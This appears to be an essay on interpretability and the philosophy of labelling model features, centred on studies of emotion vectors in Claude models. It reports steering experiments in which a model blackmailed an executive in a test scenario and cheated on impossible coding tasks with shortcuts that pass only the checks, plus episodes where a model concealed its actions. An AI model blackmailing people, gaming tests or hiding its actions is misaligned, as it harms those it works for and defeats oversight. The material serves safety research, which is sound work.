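Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that every model has a single ideal explanation. On their view, an explanation is faithful if its steps match the model's activations layer by layer, and matching its outputs isn't enough. This is a good standard for choosing between algorithms, but it doesn't always help us choose between labels. "All sides equal" and "all angles equal" describe exactly the same triangles. If a network measures the sides, we have a reason to prefer the first label. But if a later layer contains only a number that is 1 for these triangles and 0 for others, both labels fit it perfectly.

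The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that content depends partly on what we want to explain. On her view, a theory of a computing system specifies the mathematical function the system computes, and researchers add a gloss about what the function's values stand for in the world to explain how the system manages some task. We might say that a filter represents edges if it helps an animal see, but we would describe the same filter differently in a system that helps an animal hear. The gloss isn't arbitrary, because "edges" explains the animal's success only if the filter's output correlates with edges in the animal's surroundings.

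A network can also use one activation for two purposes. Suppose it encodes "large" along (1, 0) and "grey" along (0, 1), and the activation for an elephant is (0.8, 0.6). One circuit projects this activation onto (0.8, 0.6), gets 1, and retrieves facts about elephants. Another uses only the first entry, 0.8, to determine whether the object would fit through a door. "Elephant" is the useful label for explaining the first circuit, and "large and grey" is the useful label for explaining the second.

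In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. Two people can rely on different patterns in the same data and both predict well, though each makes some errors. Suppose one label is wrong about a feature's activity on 40 of 1,000 texts, and a much shorter label is wrong on 50 others. The two labels are rivals by the first step of the procedure, and neither is exactly right. Which one to use depends on how much accuracy we would give up for a simpler label. Dennett would deny that some further fact makes one of them the true label.

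W. V. Quine defended a stronger kind of indeterminacy. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and Quine argued that nothing about the speakers' behaviour settles which. The frog's signal raises a similar problem, and a model's feature may too if the things it could represent always occurred together in training.

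It is reasonable to conclude that the choice between two labels is indeterminate only after trying to tell them apart. New inputs can often separate properties that always occurred together in training, and labels that apply to exactly the same inputs may still imply different steps in the model's computation. The labels that remain after these tests usually predict the same behaviour, and the purpose of the explanation is a good enough reason to choose one.

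### How far the comparison with action goes

Anscombe and Davidson were writing about people, so applying their ideas to features is only a comparison, but one of Davidson's distinctions carries over well. How we describe two events doesn't affect whether one caused the other, but it does affect whether one explains the other. Suppose a researcher steers a model along a direction and its output starts to include pleas for help. If the researcher calls this "the desperation direction" and a colleague calls it "the deadline direction", both can truly say that the steering caused the pleas.

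The experiment doesn't show that the model begged because the direction represents desperation, since the colleague could claim with as much support that the direction represents deadlines. To get from showing that a part matters to showing what it does, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation the part is supposed to perform and working out what else should change if it does. Here, that would mean varying desperation while keeping deadlines fixed.

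The comparison can also mislead. "He flipped the switch" and "he alerted the prowler" are both true of the same action, but "it represents desperation" and "it represents deadlines" may conflict, because they are claims about the direction's content and not just names for it. If the direction is inactive whenever someone is desperate without a deadline, "it represents desperation" is probably false, even if many people call it the desperation direction.

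Anscombe's ordering is harder to apply because it depends on the reasons of the man at the pump, and a feature has no reasons. We can still arrange descriptions of a feature in a similar series: certain neurons are active, the feature signals an open bracket, a closing bracket becomes more likely, and the text comes out well formed. As in Anscombe's series, each description includes more of the circumstances. But we would explain why the feature is active by citing a cause, or perhaps a fact about what training rewarded.

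Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't apply to a feature because a feature is only part of a system. We would ask the man why he was pumping, not a muscle in his arm. A feature's inability to speak isn't the reason, since Anscombe allows that a bird can mean to land on a twig. If her question applies to AI at all, it applies to what the whole model does. A language model can answer it in words, but the answer is one more output, and researchers would still have to test whether it describes what happened inside the model.

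## A disputed example: emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm. They also claim that these representations influence its behavior enough to justify the term "functional emotions", which need not involve feeling anything. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, though a different label might fit some of the representations. Whether the second claim holds depends on what an emotion has to do to count as functional.

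### How the researchers made the vectors

Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of the 171 emotion words and 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and circumstances. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the right emotion came across.

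For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Averaging again over the 1,200 stories for an emotion $e$ gives a single activation $\bar h_e$. Subtracting the average over all the emotions leaves what is distinctive about this one:

$$d_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar h_k.$$

Some of that difference may have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on dialogues with no emotional content and found the directions $u_j$ along which these varied most, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation. They removed these directions to get the final emotion vector:

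$$v_e = d_e - \sum_j (d_e \cdot u_j)\,u_j.$$

Suppose the activations on the toy layer with three entries average (1.5, 1.8, 3.2) over the desperate stories and (0.3, 0.2, 3.0) over all the stories. The difference is (1.2, 1.6, 0.2). If the activations on neutral dialogues vary mainly along (0, 0, 1), removing that direction leaves (1.2, 1.6, 0), which points the same way as the desperation direction (0.6, 0.8, 0).

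Claude wrote stories on the same 100 topics for every emotion. One topic was a tenant receiving an eviction notice, so there were calm stories about evictions as well as desperate ones, and the topic alone can't explain the difference between the "calm" and "desperate" vectors. But Claude could still add circumstances to suit the emotion. In one desperate story, a man's rent check has bounced and he has three projects due by Monday. If many desperate stories contain deadlines, the "desperate" vector will partly reflect deadlines. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their vectors probably still reflect some quirks of the stories.

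### Do the vectors track emotions in new texts?

The researchers projected activations from a large set of other documents onto each vector, and the passages with the highest projections illustrated the vector's emotion. They also checked which words each vector makes more likely. For "desperate", these included "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", which describes a situation rather than a feeling.

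A better test varied only the dose in a prompt where a user tells Claude how many milligrams of Tylenol they have just taken for back pain. Sofroniew and colleagues report that as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. A detector of emotional vocabulary would not have responded this way, because the wording hardly changed.

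In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The user expresses no fear in either case, so the vector can't just be tracking the user's mood. It could still represent danger instead of fear, since both increase with the dose here. To separate them, researchers could test the vector on a message from someone terrified of a harmless dose and on a table of lethal doses that mentions no fear.

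The later layers also handle negation. When a user said they did *not* feel an emotion, the early layers responded to the emotion word much as usual, but the activity dropped to nearly zero by the late layers.

Someone judging an emotion vector's label should read whole passages, not only the tokens where the vector is most active, at least for Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories with the same prompt and extracted vectors from Gemma, a Google model not trained as an assistant. For 90 of the 171 emotions (53%), the token the vector was most active on in 47,274 documents was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time. When one of an emotion's top documents contained the emotion word, the peak fell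 on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. Yet the passages around the peaks usually fit the emotion.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which is how pleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions along which their 171 vectors differed most. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. People had rated 45 of the emotions in an earlier study, and for these emotions, the vectors' positions along the first direction had a correlation of 0.81 with rated valence, while their positions along the second had a correlation of 0.66 with rated arousal.

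This is weak evidence that Claude represents emotions in any demanding sense. The researchers call it a sanity check and expect that a simple model of word meanings would produce something similar. Hollowell's results partly support that expectation. Gemma's word embeddings are the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them. In these embeddings, the correlation was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Two-thirds of the way through the model, it was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal.

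The valence result holds up well in two smaller open models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the highest correlations from any layer, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's 0.81, which was measured at a single layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation fell sharply partway through the network.

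Arousal is less reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus and up to 0.45 with stories written by Gemma, whichever model they were studying. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 is close to the original 0.66, but the median fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. The way researchers collect activations may also affect the results. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 21 emotions across twelve models using only third-person descriptions, because first-person role-play can shift the extracted direction.

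### Steering Claude's preferences

To find out whether Claude uses the vectors, the researchers wrote 64 activities, such as being trusted with something important and helping to defraud elderly people. They had Claude choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

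They then steered Claude while it read half of the activities but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time over some alternative would win about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's normal activation predicted Claude's preferences.

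That last figure is the most convincing part of the experiment because it connects the effects of steering with differences that occur without it. But the steering was strong enough that Claude sometimes lost track of the activity it was asked about. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, a strength of 0.5. When the researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people and steered it with the "blissful" vector, it called the activity "delightful and heartwarming" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, it talked about spreading happiness and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in preferences may therefore come from Claude misreading the options.

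The experiment also gives more evidence about valence than about particular emotions. How well a vector predicted preferences correlated at 0.76 with how pleasant Claude rated that emotion, so valence accounts for about 58% of the variation in how well the vectors predicted preferences (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Hollowell describes later work by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov that supports the same conclusion. A direction they extracted from models trained with rewards aligned closely with the valence direction of emotion vectors made from stories.

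### Blackmail and cheating

The effects on harmful behavior are harder to explain by valence alone. One test used a variant of the scenario in which Claude, as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive named Kyle over his affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released one recognises the test too often to blackmail anyone. In another test, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It could admit that it couldn't meet the time limit, or cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the kind of list used to check the function.

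The table shows the effect of adding or subtracting a vector 5% as long as a typical activation:

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The pattern was similar across seven impossible coding tasks. Cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

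General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. Other emotion vectors also behaved differently at the same strengths. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased it, but with stronger steering Claude told the whole company about the affair, leaving it nothing to threaten the executive with.

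To study Claude's ordinary behavior, the researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each without steering. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" activity before Claude began its response. This is suggestive, but six prompts are few, and they may have differed in other ways that made blackmail more likely. The drop in blackmail from 22% to 0% when the researchers subtracted the vector is better evidence that Claude was relying on something along that direction.

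These effects haven't been independently replicated. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues steered their models. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, intervened on two small Qwen models, but only tested how well the models judged whether texts were positive or negative. Deleting the subspace spanned by eight emotion directions reduced accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, while deleting random subspaces with the same number of dimensions reduced it by 0.8 and 0.5.

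However, deleting the emotion subspace changed the activations much more than deleting a random one. When Khan and colleagues scaled the change down to the size of the random one, the extra loss was 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film reviews, it was small enough to be due to chance. The emotion subspace also contained 41–67% of the direction that separated positive from negative texts, so the damage may have come from losing general sentiment rather than emotions in particular. These findings don't refute the results for Claude, which concern a much larger model and different behavior, but similar controls would make those results more convincing.

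### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether an active "desperate" vector while Claude writes an email means that Claude is desperate, and they adopted a narrower interpretation.

The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the message's own, such as a cheerful plan to drive through the night without sleep. Across these messages, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their activity just before Claude's reply. Activity just before the reply predicted activity during it better (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). So the vectors switch from the emotion relevant to the user's words to the one relevant to Claude's.

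When a text introduced two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. The researchers also found a second set of vectors for the emotions of whoever was not speaking, nearly at right angles to the vectors for the current speaker. Both sets worked the same way for a user, the AI assistant and characters called Person 1 and Person 2, and none of the vectors they found was specific to Claude.

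Sofroniew and colleagues therefore describe the vectors as "local", meaning that each represents the emotion concept that matters for understanding the current text and predicting what comes next. Local activity can still depend on earlier text. In one pair of prompts, a user says their marriage has been going really well or really badly, then describes the same anniversary party. The "happy" vector's activity in the late layers differed between the two prompts during the identical description, and the difference was large just before Claude's reply.

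### A probe for lasting emotions

The researchers also looked for a direction that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the character was talking about something else. They generated dialogues that each began with a description of how a speaker felt, and trained a probe to identify the emotion from activations during that speaker's turns. There were 15 possible emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On the 10% of the dialogues held out for testing, the probe did far better:

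| What the speaker did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story | 76.0% |
| Discussed other people | 82.6% |

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues rather than lasting emotional states, because it did badly on ordinary documents. Its activity on them was very low overall, and the passages with the highest activity had little discernible emotional content.

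I think they were right. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training ones, so both sets would share the same quirks. The opening descriptions are another possible shortcut. A model can draw on earlier text while processing later text, so the probe might have detected traces of a sentence such as "Cameron is desperate" even if the model wasn't tracking Cameron's state for any other purpose.

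Claude could still have lasting states of this kind despite the failure. It might represent them non-linearly, or leave them in the activations for earlier tokens and retrieve them through attention when needed.

In the same search, the researchers extracted vectors from dialogues in which someone felt one emotion and displayed another, such as a desperate man who stays calm when a colleague gets his promotion. They labelled these "emotion deflection" vectors, instead of using more obvious labels such as "hidden desperation", for three reasons. When they steered with the one from the desperation dialogues, a character whose marriage was falling apart said, "I'm not desperate. I'm just a little down." The corresponding vector for anger was active on denials such as "I am not angry". Steering with these vectors also had little effect on blackmail, although hidden anger might be expected to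 increase it.

### Which description is right?

Four descriptions of the original vectors are on offer, and different results bear on each:

| Description | Best support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of an emotion | "Afraid" rises with the Tylenol dose although the wording hardly changes | Activity that follows danger or deadlines when the emotion is absent |
| The emotion relevant at this point in the text | The vectors switch between the user's message and Claude's reply | A vector that stays active for a sad character through unrelated passages |
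| A position on valence and arousal | Correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 with human ratings | Different effects from two emotions in the same position |
| A functional emotion | "Desperate" raises blackmail from 22% to 72% | Effects unlike those of the emotion in people, or effects that really come from something else, such as deadlines |

The first two are compatible, because one describes what a vector represents and the other describes when it is active. Valence and arousal are only part of what the vectors represent. Most people would call both nervousness and desperation unpleasant and fairly intense, yet steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, while steering away from "desperate" reduced it. In the transcripts steered away from "nervous", Claude sounded confident and expressed few moral doubts.

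The main alternative to the emotion labels comes from *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, which proposes that the vectors track kinds of situation, such as having fewer and fewer options, that people tend to describe in emotional language. On this view, steering towards "desperate" works because it makes Claude act as characters usually do in that kind of situation.

Nothing in the study rules this out for "desperate". The vector was active when a user had no savings and an eviction notice, when Claude was running out of tokens in a long coding session, after Claude's code kept failing the tests, and when the email assistant had seven minutes left before restrictions took effect. In each case, somebody was running out of options and might well have been desperate. To apply the usual procedure for rival labels, researchers would need cases where only one label applies, such as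 a traveller who has missed the last flight and calmly accepts it, or someone frantic about lost keys who has a spare set in the next room.

The paper on situational contexts also uses evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. In that model, steering towards pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common and steering towards unpleasant ones made them less common, but "desperate" activity also rose before the model cheated. The paper argues that situations explain this combination more simply than emotions do. I don't find this convincing, because a person may also be reckless when elated, careful when afraid and willing to cheat when desperate.

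In another of its examples, Mythos Preview produced a wrong proof. "Desperate" activity fell once the model settled on an approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" activity rose as it presented the result. People are also often satisfied with a wrong proof when they haven't noticed the mistake.

The paper's main proposal is to run the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic had reported SAE features for concealment and strategic manipulation in these episodes, but had not reported whether the emotion vectors were active. If they were inactive, that would be a good reason not to rely on them alone to detect dangerous behavior. But it wouldn't show that "desperate" is the wrong label for the vector that is active when Claude cheats, since a model could represent both emotions and other things.

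### Are these functional emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but deny that this amounts to having functional emotions. In their view, emotions have two functions, and the study doesn't fully establish either in Claude. They don't require a body or conscious feelings for functional emotions.

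The first function is to interpret situations flexibly. The same event may frighten one person and excite another, depending on what each thinks is at stake. Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude does something like this. But brain studies have found that the same emotion is accompanied by different patterns of activity in different people and on different occasions. Goldenberg and Gross therefore think a single consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means.

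This objection is weaker than it looks. The method averages activations over 1,200 stories for each emotion, so it would produce one vector per emotion even if they varied a lot from story to story. The vector isn't evidence, then, that every instance of fear in Claude is the same. A consistent vector can also be part of a flexible process. For example, the "afraid" vector activated differently on nearly identical sentences about Tylenol because Claude's processing took the dose into account.

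Their second, more serious objection is that Claude's vectors influence its output just as any other feature of the context does, without reorganizing how it processes information. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they prepare to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross regard such changes as part of the emotion itself.

Sofroniew and colleagues define "functional emotions" much less strictly, as patterns of expression and behavior that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts. They say that these may work quite differently from human emotions. One difference they point out is that someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors follow the text. But they doubt that persistence is the right test for a language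 model, which can look back at earlier text when needed instead of keeping a state active.

The paper's best reply to the charge that Claude only represents emotion concepts is that those representations affect its behavior. A novelist can represent a character's desperation without acting desperately. But Claude works by playing the part of an assistant, so its representation of what the assistant would feel helps determine what it does, including which emails it sends. That is a good reason not to dismiss the vectors as mere knowledge about emotions, though it doesn't show that they do everything emotions do in people.

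If "desperate" and the other labels are correct, the evidence supports "functional emotions" as Sofroniew and colleagues define the term, but not as Goldenberg and Gross use it. "Representations of emotion concepts that influence behavior" would be a safer description, because many readers will take "functional emotions" to mean more than the researchers tested.

Goldenberg and Gross also go beyond the evidence when they say that Claude's attention doesn't narrow. They infer this from the fixed sequence of computations that a language model performs for each token. But the activations determine which earlier tokens the attention heads draw on, so an emotion vector could change that. When the researchers steered Claude towards "desperate" in the blackmail test, its written reasoning became increasingly frantic, and in one transcript it cycled through its options. Further experiments could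 measure whether the steering reduces the number of options Claude considers, whether its attention heads concentrate on the threat, and whether either change continues after the steering stops. Goldenberg and Gross say that lasting changes of this kind, across several parts of the system, would persuade them that a language model has emotions.
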